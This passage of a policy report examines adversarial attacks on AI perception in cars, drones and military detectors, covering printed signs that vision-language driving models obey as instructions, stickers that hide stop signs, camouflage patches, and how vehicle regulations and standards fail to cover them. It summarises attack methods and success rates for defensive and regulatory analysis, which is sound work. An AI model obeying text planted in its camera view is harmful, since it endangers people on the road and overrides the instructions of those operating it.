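Vision-language models steer some experimental cars and drones. These models process images and text together and express their decisions in words. Such a model may follow the words on a poster as an instruction, much as the commercial models in the cancer experiment followed text hidden in scans.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used software to search for the sign wording, colours and placement that a model was most likely to obey. Their attacker can query the model beforehand and knows its standing instructions, but can't touch the vehicle. The signs succeeded in 95.5% of attempts against a drone system that tracks vehicles, 81.8% against the research driving model DriveLM and 72.8% against a drone choosing a place to land. They succeeded in at least 87% of attempts against a small real robot vehicle. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a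 self-driving car* gives 68.1% for the landing test, and 92% when the model's choices fed back into a flight simulator.

Small changes in a sign's design could decide whether an attack worked. Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) reports that DriveLM ignored the word "Proceed" in black on neon green but obeyed it in yellow on a darker green, with pedestrians on the crossing. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* notes that success rates in the driving tests differed widely between the two models the researchers tried. A carmaker that changed its supplier could therefore change its exposure substantially without knowing it.

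*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents attacks using printed text that work even when the attacker does not know what the user has asked the model to do.

A driving model cannot ignore all written words, because drivers have to obey some of them. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence checks whether the text fits the rest of the scene. For instance, when a sign misled a drone about where to land, the defence compared the text with the people visible on the roof and chose another roof.

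The 81.8% for DriveLM measures changes in the model's decision, not collisions. Whether a car would hit anyone also depends on its other systems. A "Proceed" poster will do less harm if a separate emergency brake can overrule the language model. Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing driverless vehicles yet.

### Testing the whole vehicle

A regulator who sees only a score for the sign-recognition model can overestimate the danger of attacks that hide signs and underestimate the danger of fake signs. The regulator can also miss a vulnerable product. RP2, for example, scored 18.9% but fooled one car every time.

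*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes a similar point about driving as a whole. It cites attacks that made an object detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect when the tracking, planning and control software was also running. It argues for tests on real hardware that responds to what its sensors detect. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes the vehicle's other safety mechanisms and a driver who can react, which most earlier studies left out. However, all of its tests are simulated, and its driver follows fixed rules.

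Whole-vehicle tests are slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past each sign three times. Thirty drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the sunlight would have changed too much for the results to be comparable. Outside testers are also limited to transfer attacks, because only the maker has the model's weights.

The best test would use both the model's weights and the finished car. The maker could attack its own model with full knowledge of it, print the strongest attacks and show them to the car at normal road speeds, reporting separately on attacks that hide signs and attacks that fake them. Using the weights matters because a car that resists attacks designed for other models may still fail against one designed for its own. Only a test on the finished car can show how memory, emergency braking and other safeguards affect the result. The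 maker would need to repeat the test after software updates, which can change the memory rules as well as the model.

Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to name them. Instead they published a list of five models, four of which they had tested, so owners can't tell which car failed to detect a stickered stop sign or whether its maker has since fixed the fault. A regulator with the power to demand the test results could find out.

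### Attacks on public roads

No malicious attack of this kind on a public road appears to have been documented as of early December 2026. The known cases are experiments by researchers.

As with medical AI, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. The attacker in Burbano and colleagues' scenario removes the sign afterwards, and an infrared display can be switched off, so an investigator might find no visible reason why the car braked.

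*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of people who work on self-driving vehicles, reports that 84% of the participants who asked for better defences were academics, and concludes that industry worries less about attacks. That inference is weak unless academics made up a smaller share of all participants. One participant thought the subject would be neglected "maybe only until the accident happens".

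The closest thing to an attack in the news involves traffic cones rather than an altered sign. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who pulls in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, surrounds them with cones and throws eggs at them. He did this seven times in October 2026 alone, and Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000. The taxis recognise the cones correctly and stop because their software treats cones as marking a no-go zone.

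Anyone who only wants to stop a driverless car can therefore do it without fooling the model. An adversarial sign would appeal to someone who wanted the car to do something more dangerous, or who didn't want to be seen interfering with it. The Denver district attorney's office declined to press charges because the man had done no damage, and officials were looking for another legal way to stop him.

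## Cybersecurity rules for cars: UN type approval and US recalls

European and Japanese authorities check a car model's cybersecurity before it can be sold. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and the safety agency mostly acts after a fault is found. A sticker that keeps a car from recognizing a stop sign fits neither system well. A European authority would first have to decide whether the sticker is a cybersecurity threat, and the American agency would have to decide whether a car that misses the sign is defective.

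### Two stages of approval

The European and Japanese checks follow UN Regulation No. 155. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) body with members from well beyond Europe, wrote the regulation. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), the EU began applying it to new vehicle types in July 2022 and extended it to existing types in July 2024.

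The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), divides approval into two stages. In the first, an authority audits the carmaker, which must show that it runs a cybersecurity management system, a working set of procedures for finding risks, testing defences, watching for attacks and responding to them. The procedures must cover a model from its development until the last car leaves the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency does this work, assessing the system and interviewing the people involved.

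The second stage concerns the vehicle type. The maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protections and test them. The authority checks the documents, then tests a sample of the protections on an actual vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high. Guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) also separate the stages, with an application form and report for each.

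This sampling has the same weakness as the FDA's reliance on a device maker's own threat model. The authority tests whether the maker has built the protections it documented. If the maker never considered altered road signs, it has documented no protection against them, and the authority has no particular reason to test the car against them.

In one respect the authority has more control over manufacturers than the FDA does. It must refuse approval if the maker has not considered every threat on a fixed list in Annex 5 to the regulation.

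### Is a sticker on the threat list?

Annex 5 lists about thirty types of threat, with examples and protections for each. Most involve ordinary hacking, such as break-ins to the maker's servers, infected USB sticks and forged software updates. None of the entries mentions a road sign, a camera or machine learning. The table pairs each attack on AI models that a carmaker might worry about with the nearest entry in the annex.

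| Attack | Nearest entry in Annex 5 | Protection in Annex 5 | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker that hides a road sign | Manipulating the information that a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No, because the attacker never touches the car |
| Poster that only the car takes for a sign | Accepting information from an untrusted source | Verify the authenticity of messages | No, because paper carries no digital signature |
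| Laser pulses fired at the lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Hardly, because the lidar has to accept light from outside |
| Supplier's model with a backdoor | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Follow best practice in development | Partly |
| Model altered during an update | Compromise of update procedures | Secure update procedures | Yes |
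| Model copied out of the car | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control | Yes |

The list therefore covers attacks on the model file reasonably well. It is weakest on evasion, the subject of nearly all the traffic-sign experiments.

The entry in the first row comes closest to covering a sticker. The annex's example is a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor, changing what it measures without breaking into any computer, much as a sticker changes what the camera records. A maker could read the entry broadly enough to include altered signs, or could exclude them because the entry falls under the heading on physical manipulation of systems and a sign at a junction is not part of any system in the car.

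The definitions can support either reading. Cybersecurity means protecting vehicles "and their functions" from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Reading signs is a function of the car, and the camera is an electronic component, but the sticker leaves the camera working as designed. The definition of a vulnerability is broader and covers any weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, which fits a sign-reading model's susceptibility to stickers well.

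Regulation 155 is probably better read as covering sticker attacks, because the risk assessment for a vehicle type has to cover every threat in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". Where the annex's protection doesn't suit a risk, the manufacturer has to find one that does. The annex also directs manufacturers to consider an attack's possible effects, starting with the safe operation of the vehicle. An engineer who works backwards from a car driving through a stop sign will fairly quickly identify stickers as a possible cause.

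That reading would be hard to enforce. The authority has explicit grounds to refuse approval if a maker ignores a listed threat, but for an unlisted one it must first argue that the risk is relevant. The maker can answer that nobody has documented a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. I would expect the authority to approve an application that doesn't mention altered signs.

Comparing data from different sources, which the annex lists as a protection against manipulated sensor data, would help, although it appears next to entries on falsified mileage. A car whose map shows a stop sign at the next junction is harder to fool with a sticker on that sign. The comparison is less useful for temporary roadwork signs, which the map may not contain.

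#### The 2023 amendment

The forum has already revised the list once. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks the forum's papers, the revision aimed to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing, in which an attacker passes off false information as genuine. Of the 58 parties applying the regulation, 35 were present for the vote, and all 35 voted in favour. The amendment took effect on 5 January 2024.

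The spoofing entry now gives as examples the messages cars send to announce their positions or coordinate manoeuvres, and signals from navigation satellites. Satellite navigation had been on the agenda for some time, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists several proposals on it from the engineering society SAE in November 2022. All of these examples are transmissions, and the amendment left out false signs, an older way of giving a car false information.

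The protection that goes with the entry is to verify that messages are authentic and intact. That is only a partial answer even for radio messages. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that a digital signature shows who sent a message and cannot show that its content is true. A hacked car with valid credentials could broadcast a false warning of emergency braking, and other cars would have about a tenth of a second to decide whether to believe it. (The paper proposes a defence but has not tested it.)

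#### After approval

Regulation 155 has stronger rules for the period after a car goes on sale. The maker must continually look for new attacks and vulnerabilities, deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with those that need a response, and report to the authority at least once a year on whether its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate.

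Regulation 155 could affect how carmakers handle published research. When Wang's team told four makers that it had attacked their cars, the maker of the car that missed a stop sign with stickers on it could decide how to respond. If the same system were in a car approved under Regulation 155, the maker would have to assess the finding, and an authority could ask about the result.

Attacks that nobody reports are harder to find. Under the regulation, makers should detect them from vehicle data and logs, but if a car never detects a sign with stickers on it, its records would look the same as those from a junction without a sign.

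An authority could act on stickers without waiting for another amendment by requiring carmakers to test their cars on altered signs. Each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a secure database before it first grants approvals and whenever it changes its criteria, so the new requirement would start a review. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If they can't agree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation that all of them must follow.

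### Three engineering standards and a gap between them

Regulation 155 leaves the engineering method to the maker. The Vehicle Certification Agency maps the regulation's requirements closely to ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. A footnote in the regulation lists this standard and an early version of ISO 21448 as examples of what an authority's staff should know. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. The footnote predates ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. All three documents are voluntary.

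#### ISO/SAE 21434

A security engineer who follows ISO/SAE 21434 lists what needs protection and works out how an attacker could harm it. The engineer then rates how bad the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, and combines the two into a risk rating. The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The harm from a stickered stop sign is easy to rate, because the car might drive through a junction and kill someone. Feasibility is harder, because the standard allows several ways to rate it. One method is based on how the attacker reaches the system, with attacks over the internet rated most feasible and those that need physical access rated least. The sticker fits none of the categories, and an engineer who had to choose would probably pick physical access, which gives the lowest rating. Another method is based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge,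 opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs. By this method the sticker attack rates as much more feasible, since the equipment is a printer and the sign is unguarded day and night.

Two engineers can therefore both follow the standard and rate the same sticker differently, one as a remote possibility and the other as a serious risk. Talluri found a similar problem with robustness tests, where the same model could pass or fail depending on the attacks the tester chose.

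#### ISO 21448

A driving function can be inadequate for a situation even when no part has failed and no programmer has made a mistake. For example, low sun may blind a camera, or the software may misclassify the moon as a yellow light. Developers following ISO 21448 look for such triggering conditions, improve the function or restrict its use, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A sign that the car can't read fits this description, and such analyses routinely cover worn or dirty signs. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers graffiti that happens to hide a stop sign from passing cars, but not the same pattern sprayed by someone who knows what it will do, although the car makes the same mistake in both cases.

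The case should then pass to the security team. But a team that works from ISO/SAE 21434 mostly thinks about electronics that an attacker could compromise, and here it will find none. It may well conclude that this is a perception problem for the safety team, so each team can reasonably believe that the other is dealing with it.

The safety team's methods wouldn't work against a deliberate attack, because they depend largely on how often a condition occurs in traffic, and the exact pattern that makes a model fail hardly ever occurs by accident.

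#### ISO/PAS 8800

The newest document is probably the best one for addressing the problem. It covers dangerous behaviour that results from an AI component's inadequate outputs, which includes failing to recognise a sign, whether or not an attacker altered it. A maker could use the document to set robustness targets for the sign-reading model and have the security team supply the worst patterns it can compute.

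However, ISO/PAS 8800 is a safety document, and a developer could follow it conscientiously while testing only for fog, dirt and faded paint. It is also a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw after a few years.

None of the three documents clearly assigns responsibility for covering deliberate attacks on a car's perception, though none forbids a maker from covering them. An approval authority could address this gap by asking every applicant which team tested what happens when somebody alters a sign on purpose.

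A carmaker can buy its sign recognition from a supplier, and the supplier may be the only one who has the model's weights. Only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they have to manage the risks that come from their suppliers, usually by contract. A maker that wants the model tested against attackers who know its weights may have to write that into the contract.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

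On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called this a major step, ten years after people had first expected driverless cars to be common. The rules exist in two nearly identical versions because the countries involved belong to two treaties.

The first version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July 2026, and the regulation becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. That many objections seem unlikely, since The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the members took part in the June vote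 and all of those agreed.

The second version, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency. China has described a national regulation that is based on the draft but has more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

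Both versions require the maker to run an audited safety management system, to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor it after sale. The maker must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The car must record safety-relevant data.

#### Attacks under the automated-driving rules

These rules may cover attacks that use stickers on road signs more easily than Regulation 155 does, because they regulate how the car behaves. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to relevant objects and events. These requirements apply whether a sign is dirty or sabotaged.

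However, the draft has no numerical performance requirements, so a lot depends on which situations are tested. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), draft guidance lets the authority run its own confirmatory tests, including in simulation and outside the conditions the maker designed the system for. An assessor could easily include a few altered road signs.

Other parts of the guidance could work against this. SAE has proposed that whether a performance problem found after sale is an unreasonable risk should depend solely on how often it happens and how severe it is. That is sensible for ordinary faults, but an attack has a frequency of zero until someone carries it out.

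A British proposal for the guidance could also give attackers another way to manipulate driverless cars. The cars must respond to police officers and other road-safety agents, and the proposal's examples of how these people give instructions include written signs. A car that obeys a handwritten "Pull over" sign therefore needs a way to check that the person holding it has the authority to stop traffic. Burbano and colleagues got research models to obey unauthorised printed signs.

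#### The cybersecurity text

The new rules rely on the old ones for cybersecurity. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new framework as treating cybersecurity as a responsibility for the car's whole life, consistent with Regulation 155. The framework therefore has the same strengths and weakness as the Annex 5 list.

The details are still under discussion. In January 2026 the United States asked that the global version include cybersecurity if the UN regulation did (GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA*). The UN's cybersecurity group had the matter on its agenda in April and, after the vote, at a meeting that began on 29 June and another in September. A draft on incident reports, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have makers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic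 control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions, but an adversarial sticker doesn't obviously threaten one.

The UK has pointed out another gap in Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers. A company that operates a fleet of driverless taxis is a customer, so this requirement does not cover it. If hackers broke into the operator's systems, the cars might accept their commands. The UK's paper, in a collection from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggests addressing this in Annex 5.

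In September 2026 the group didn't get to that proposal, but it invited participants to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5", according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A refresh is the best opportunity to add altered signs and manipulated sensor inputs to the list. The change is unlikely to come soon, because the group had already drafted new terms of reference that would keep it working until November 2029.

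None of this will affect the cars that Wang's team tested, because the automated-driving rules don't cover systems that assist a human driver. A separate UNECE regulation covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, and it leaves responsibility with the driver.

### The EU AI Act and cars

A summary by ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties take effect for AI in products under Annex I, with vehicle safety components as the example. Readers could conclude from this that the EU has closed the gap by another route.

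The date is right but the example is misleading. Vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, so the Act's requirements will apply to cars only if the Commission writes them into the vehicle rules, and it has no deadline for doing so. ERTICO's other date, 2 December 2027, is more reliable, because the duties apply directly from then to AI safety components in road traffic management, which are stand-alone high-risk systems. EU law will therefore require a city's traffic-control software to withstand adversarial attacks before it requires the same of cars.

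### American cars and their makers' word

No US authority approves a car before sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags. None of them covers cybersecurity or how well a car reads signs. NHTSA has finished a research project on how 81 of the standards could apply to automated vehicles, but it examined the difficulty that unusual designs have in meeting the existing standards.

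The agency's advice on attacks is voluntary. The 2022 edition of its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* recommends that makers consider manipulated sensor signals, and its examples include altered road signs, spoofed lidar and inputs that trigger false positives in machine learning. The UN list, which European makers must work through, does not include this kind of attack.

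After cars are sold, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2026 the agency asked to renew the scheme for three years, with lighter reporting and more focus on safety-critical information (NHTSA (2026)).

If a sticker on a stop sign led to a crash, this system would probably record the crash as a car running a stop sign. The report wouldn't mention the sticker unless somebody had photographed the sign. The system could detect more such cases if companies had to keep the camera images from the last few seconds before a crash and report whether a sign in them looked altered.

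### Is a car that a sticker can fool defective?

NHTSA's main power is the recall. If a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must report it, tell the owners and repair it free of charge. If the maker refuses, the agency can investigate and order a recall.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Under that test, a manufacturer could argue that a vulnerability to stickers on road signs is not a defect, because no such failures are known on public roads and encountering an altered sign is not normal operation.

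The United States has had a recall for a security weakness that only researchers had exploited. In 2015 two of them took control of a Jeep over the internet, through its entertainment system, while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the journalist's story, though it insisted that nobody had found a defect. The following year NHTSA published guidance under which a weakness that gives outsiders access to a car's critical systems may count as a safety defect even if nobody has been injured.

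The Jeep case is only a partial precedent for adversarial attacks. The hackers broke into the car's systems, and a software update could shut them out. A sticker can fool a neural network without any break-in, and no update will make the network immune to every such pattern.

A second objection is that stealing a stop sign also endangers human drivers, and nobody calls their cars defective. That argument works for a missing sign, which affects everyone, but it is weaker when every person can read the sign and only the car misses it, because the danger then comes from the car's design.

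If every car with a camera had the weakness, calling it a defect would condemn the whole industry, and a regulator would be right to hesitate. A regulator has better grounds to act when one model fails and its rivals don't. Wang and colleagues tested two cars with stop-sign recognition, and only one missed a stickered sign, which suggests that a better system was available. In those cars, however, the function only shows the driver an icon, so its failure alone would hardly be an unreasonable risk. The case would be much stronger for a car that brakes in response to the signs it recognizes.

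### What the Waymo recalls show

Waymo's recalls show how the process works for a car that is mostly software. None of those described here involved an attack.

Waymo's first recall came after two of its taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the taxis' software mispredicted how it would move. Waymo updated all its cars by mid-January 2024, without sending any to a garage, and then filed the recall in February. Both taxis made the same error because they ran the same software, which is also why a pattern that fools one car in a fleet is likely to fool the others.

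In 2026 Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, and at the end of November *Carscoops* reported that one of them still had no fix. A recall can come before a fix because the maker's duty to report begins when it decides that there is a defect. A maker therefore couldn't avoid a recall over adversarial stickers by arguing that nobody knows how to prevent such attacks.

The remedy would have to be partial. A maker could retrain the model against the known patterns, require the map to confirm what the camera reads, or switch off automatic braking for signs that only the camera has detected. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a car that waits for its map will be slower to obey a new sign. A fleet operator can also keep its taxis away from a dangerous situation until it has a repair. A maker with a million privately owned cars has to rely on its customers to act, or on over-the-air updates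 if the cars can receive them.

Recalls have a drawback as a response to attacks, because the public recall file describes the defect. Describing a braking fault harms nobody, but a file that explained which alterations hide a stop sign from a particular model would help anyone who wanted to try the attack before all the cars had been updated.

### The rule on Chinese and Russian software

The United States has one binding rule that concerns hostile interference with cars, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. Beginning with model year 2027, it bans the sale of passenger cars that contain certain software from companies linked to China or Russia, namely software that connects the car to the outside world or runs automated driving systems. A ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Makers must declare that they comply.

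The rule restricts software according to who wrote it and sets no standard for its quality, so it would bar a Chinese driving model that resisted every known attack but allows an American one that misses every stop sign with stickers on it.

Restricting where a car's software comes from makes sense against backdoors, because tests may never reveal them and the surest protection is not to buy the model from someone who might have planted one. It also makes sense when a supplier's government could order it to send out a malicious update. It does not protect against adversarial stickers, which an attacker can calculate on any similar model, wherever the car's software came from.

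The rule's definition of automated driving covers only systems that perform the whole driving task, so that part of the ban doesn't apply to sign recognition in an ordinary car with driver assistance. The rule also exempts open-source software whose complete code is publicly available, unless a company has modified it for its own product and not published the changes. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open models, usually as weights without the training data. It isn't clear whether weights count as source code, and an inspector who had them would still find it hard to tell whether they contained a backdoor.

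## Military AI: testing against an enemy and exemption from civilian law

Armies, unlike hospitals and carmakers, can't argue that nobody may ever attack their models, because they buy equipment to use against an opponent with engineers, money and a strong motive to defeat it. If one method of attack fails, the opponent will try another.

Russia's war on Ukraine has already produced crude examples. Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with tyres laid on their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find targets by image matching. Like the phishing pages with cropped and blurred images, tyres require no access to the model and no mathematics. RFE/RL also reports that Russian forces have tried patterned camouflage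 against AI-assisted drones. Neither outlet gives a success rate.

Armies do not publish how often adversarial attacks on their AI succeed. An American recall notice describes the defect, but a defence ministry that published the patterns its drones fail to detect would show the enemy how to hide. Even a list of the attacks it had tested would reveal which ones it had overlooked. The enemy also has no reason to announce a method that works. Public knowledge therefore comes mostly from unclassified experiments, many of which use images of vehicles and aircraft seen from above.

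### A small pattern on a large aircraft

A surveillance drone records more video than people can watch, so software picks out likely targets and passes them to an operator. If the software misses an aircraft, the operator may never see the footage, even though a person would spot the aircraft at once. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes camouflage designed to make the software miss aircraft. The team included staff of the Dutch defence ministry and TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

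The researchers attacked YOLOv2, a common object detector trained on a public set of satellite and aerial images. Their program placed a pattern on every aircraft in 2,200 image sections, rotated and resized it, and adjusted its colours step by step to lower the detector's confidence that an object was present. Each pattern took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card. They then tested the patterns on 850 other sections. For comparison, they covered the same area with random coloured noise, since anything laid on an aircraft hides part of it.

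The table gives average precision, which combines how many aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Unaltered images score 100% by definition because the researchers treated the detector's own detections in them as correct.

| Pattern | Share of the box around the aircraft | Score with random noise | Score with the adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
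| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

About half of the large pattern's effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The small pattern is more impressive, because it lowered the detector's score by 62 points, while noise of the same size lowered it by only 6. Two smaller patterns worked no better than one. A less colourful version did much worse, which matters to an army that also wants to hide from people.

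The researchers did all of this on a computer, with full access to the detector's weights. They expected a printed pattern to have a similar effect on a real aircraft but had not tried one.

### Four feet of paper in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patterns using a Jeep. Most of the team worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon. They designed patches against four versions of one detector, printed them on sheets up to four feet square, and fixed them to the Jeep's roof or laid them along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos of the Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet.

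In digital tests, the patches sharply lowered the detectors' scores. The average precision of one model, trained on aerial photographs of cars, fell from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random patch of the same size lowered it only to 0.27. In the desert footage, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Printing was probably not the cause, since the same prints still produced false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone.

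The likely cause is that the printed patch was too small. One of the four detectors was trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide in such an image would be 48 metres wide on the ground, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide and would fill only about four pixels by four, too few to carry a pattern. The attack was fragile even without printing. In one test, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect.

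*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Pentagon by the same group (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues), gives a slightly different account of a Jeep test. In this account, patches did interfere from about 100 feet, where detectors took the Jeep for two objects, but stopped working at greater heights. The report estimates that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from realistic surveillance distances, which is too large for any vehicle to carry.

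The report also considers a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough to track it. Like the formula for hiding a road sign, this estimate treats each frame as independent, so it probably understates how long an unchanging patch could hide the vehicle without interruption.

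Later experiments gave more mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof. It reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present to between a fifth and a third of its normal level. Strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests, cutting confidence by 85.51%, but the roof patch did better in physical tests. The experiments assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and whether lower confidence means a missed car depends on the operator's alarm threshold.

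Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their decals to colours that one printer could produce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They also subtracted the effect of sticking any object of that size on a vehicle. The simulated success rate was then 12.1%, too low to be of much use to a commander who needs to hide a truck. A test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out any rate below 13.3%, so it neither confirms nor refutes the simulation.

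Camouflage patches can also reveal a vehicle. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans, and found that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles themselves. An army could therefore find disguised vehicles by searching for the patches.

### Radar and false alarms

Some military sensors, such as synthetic aperture radar, build images from radar echoes rather than visible patterns, and they work at night and through vegetation. Metal corner reflectors bounce the signal back and appear as bright spots in the image. When RAND simulated one-foot reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images, a detector's score fell from 57% to 32%. After the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

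Retraining worked here because the researchers already knew the trick, and an enemy would switch to another. But reflectors also draw attention to the place they are meant to hide. An enemy with a suitable transmitter could instead insert false objects into the radar image, which would deceive people as well as software.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper, simpler methods often work better. That is a fair reading of the evidence on hiding, but it doesn't extend to decoys, which the report leaves for future work. The digital patches seem to have been better at creating false alarms than at hiding anything. On the model trained on drone pictures of a Humvee, the larger patch cut precision, the share of detections that were correct, from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall, the share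 of vehicles found, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. A thousand false detections might harm an army with few analysts as much as one missed vehicle.

An enemy may also prefer to break into the computers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get access. For example, an attacker who controls the network can delete an aircraft from the image instead of painting the aircraft to fool the AI.

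### How much secrecy protects a model

Armies hide both how their models work and how well they perform. RAND measured how much this secrecy helps by training a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, and attacking it with different amounts of knowledge about the model. The classifier labelled 73% of normal images correctly.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
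|---|---|
| The model's weights | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, but the model was still close to guessing among the ten classes of pictures. Fielded systems may benefit more from secrecy. The researchers who attacked four commercial cars also had to guess at hidden models, and 28 of their 30 combinations failed. The table probably shows the minimum benefit of secrecy, because a small classifier with no defences is an easy target.

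RAND also tested keeping spare models to replace one that an enemy had stolen. It split the training data three ways to make independent models. Each spare had less data to learn from and was correct only 10% to 12% of the time under attack, compared with 18% for the full model under the same attack. RAND suggests this defence only when the weights are likely to be stolen. Scrambling the pixels before the model read them made attacks much less effective, but lowered normal accuracy by 20%.

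### What DARPA has built

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on adversarial attacks. It launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences covered only specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD was to produce defences against wider ranges of attack and better ways of testing them.

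GARD's most visible products are tools such as Armory, a testbed in which researchers can try their defences against known attacks and vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open software library for attacking and defending models, which GARD helped to develop further. RAND's team used the same library to make its desert patches. In March 2024 DARPA handed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported.

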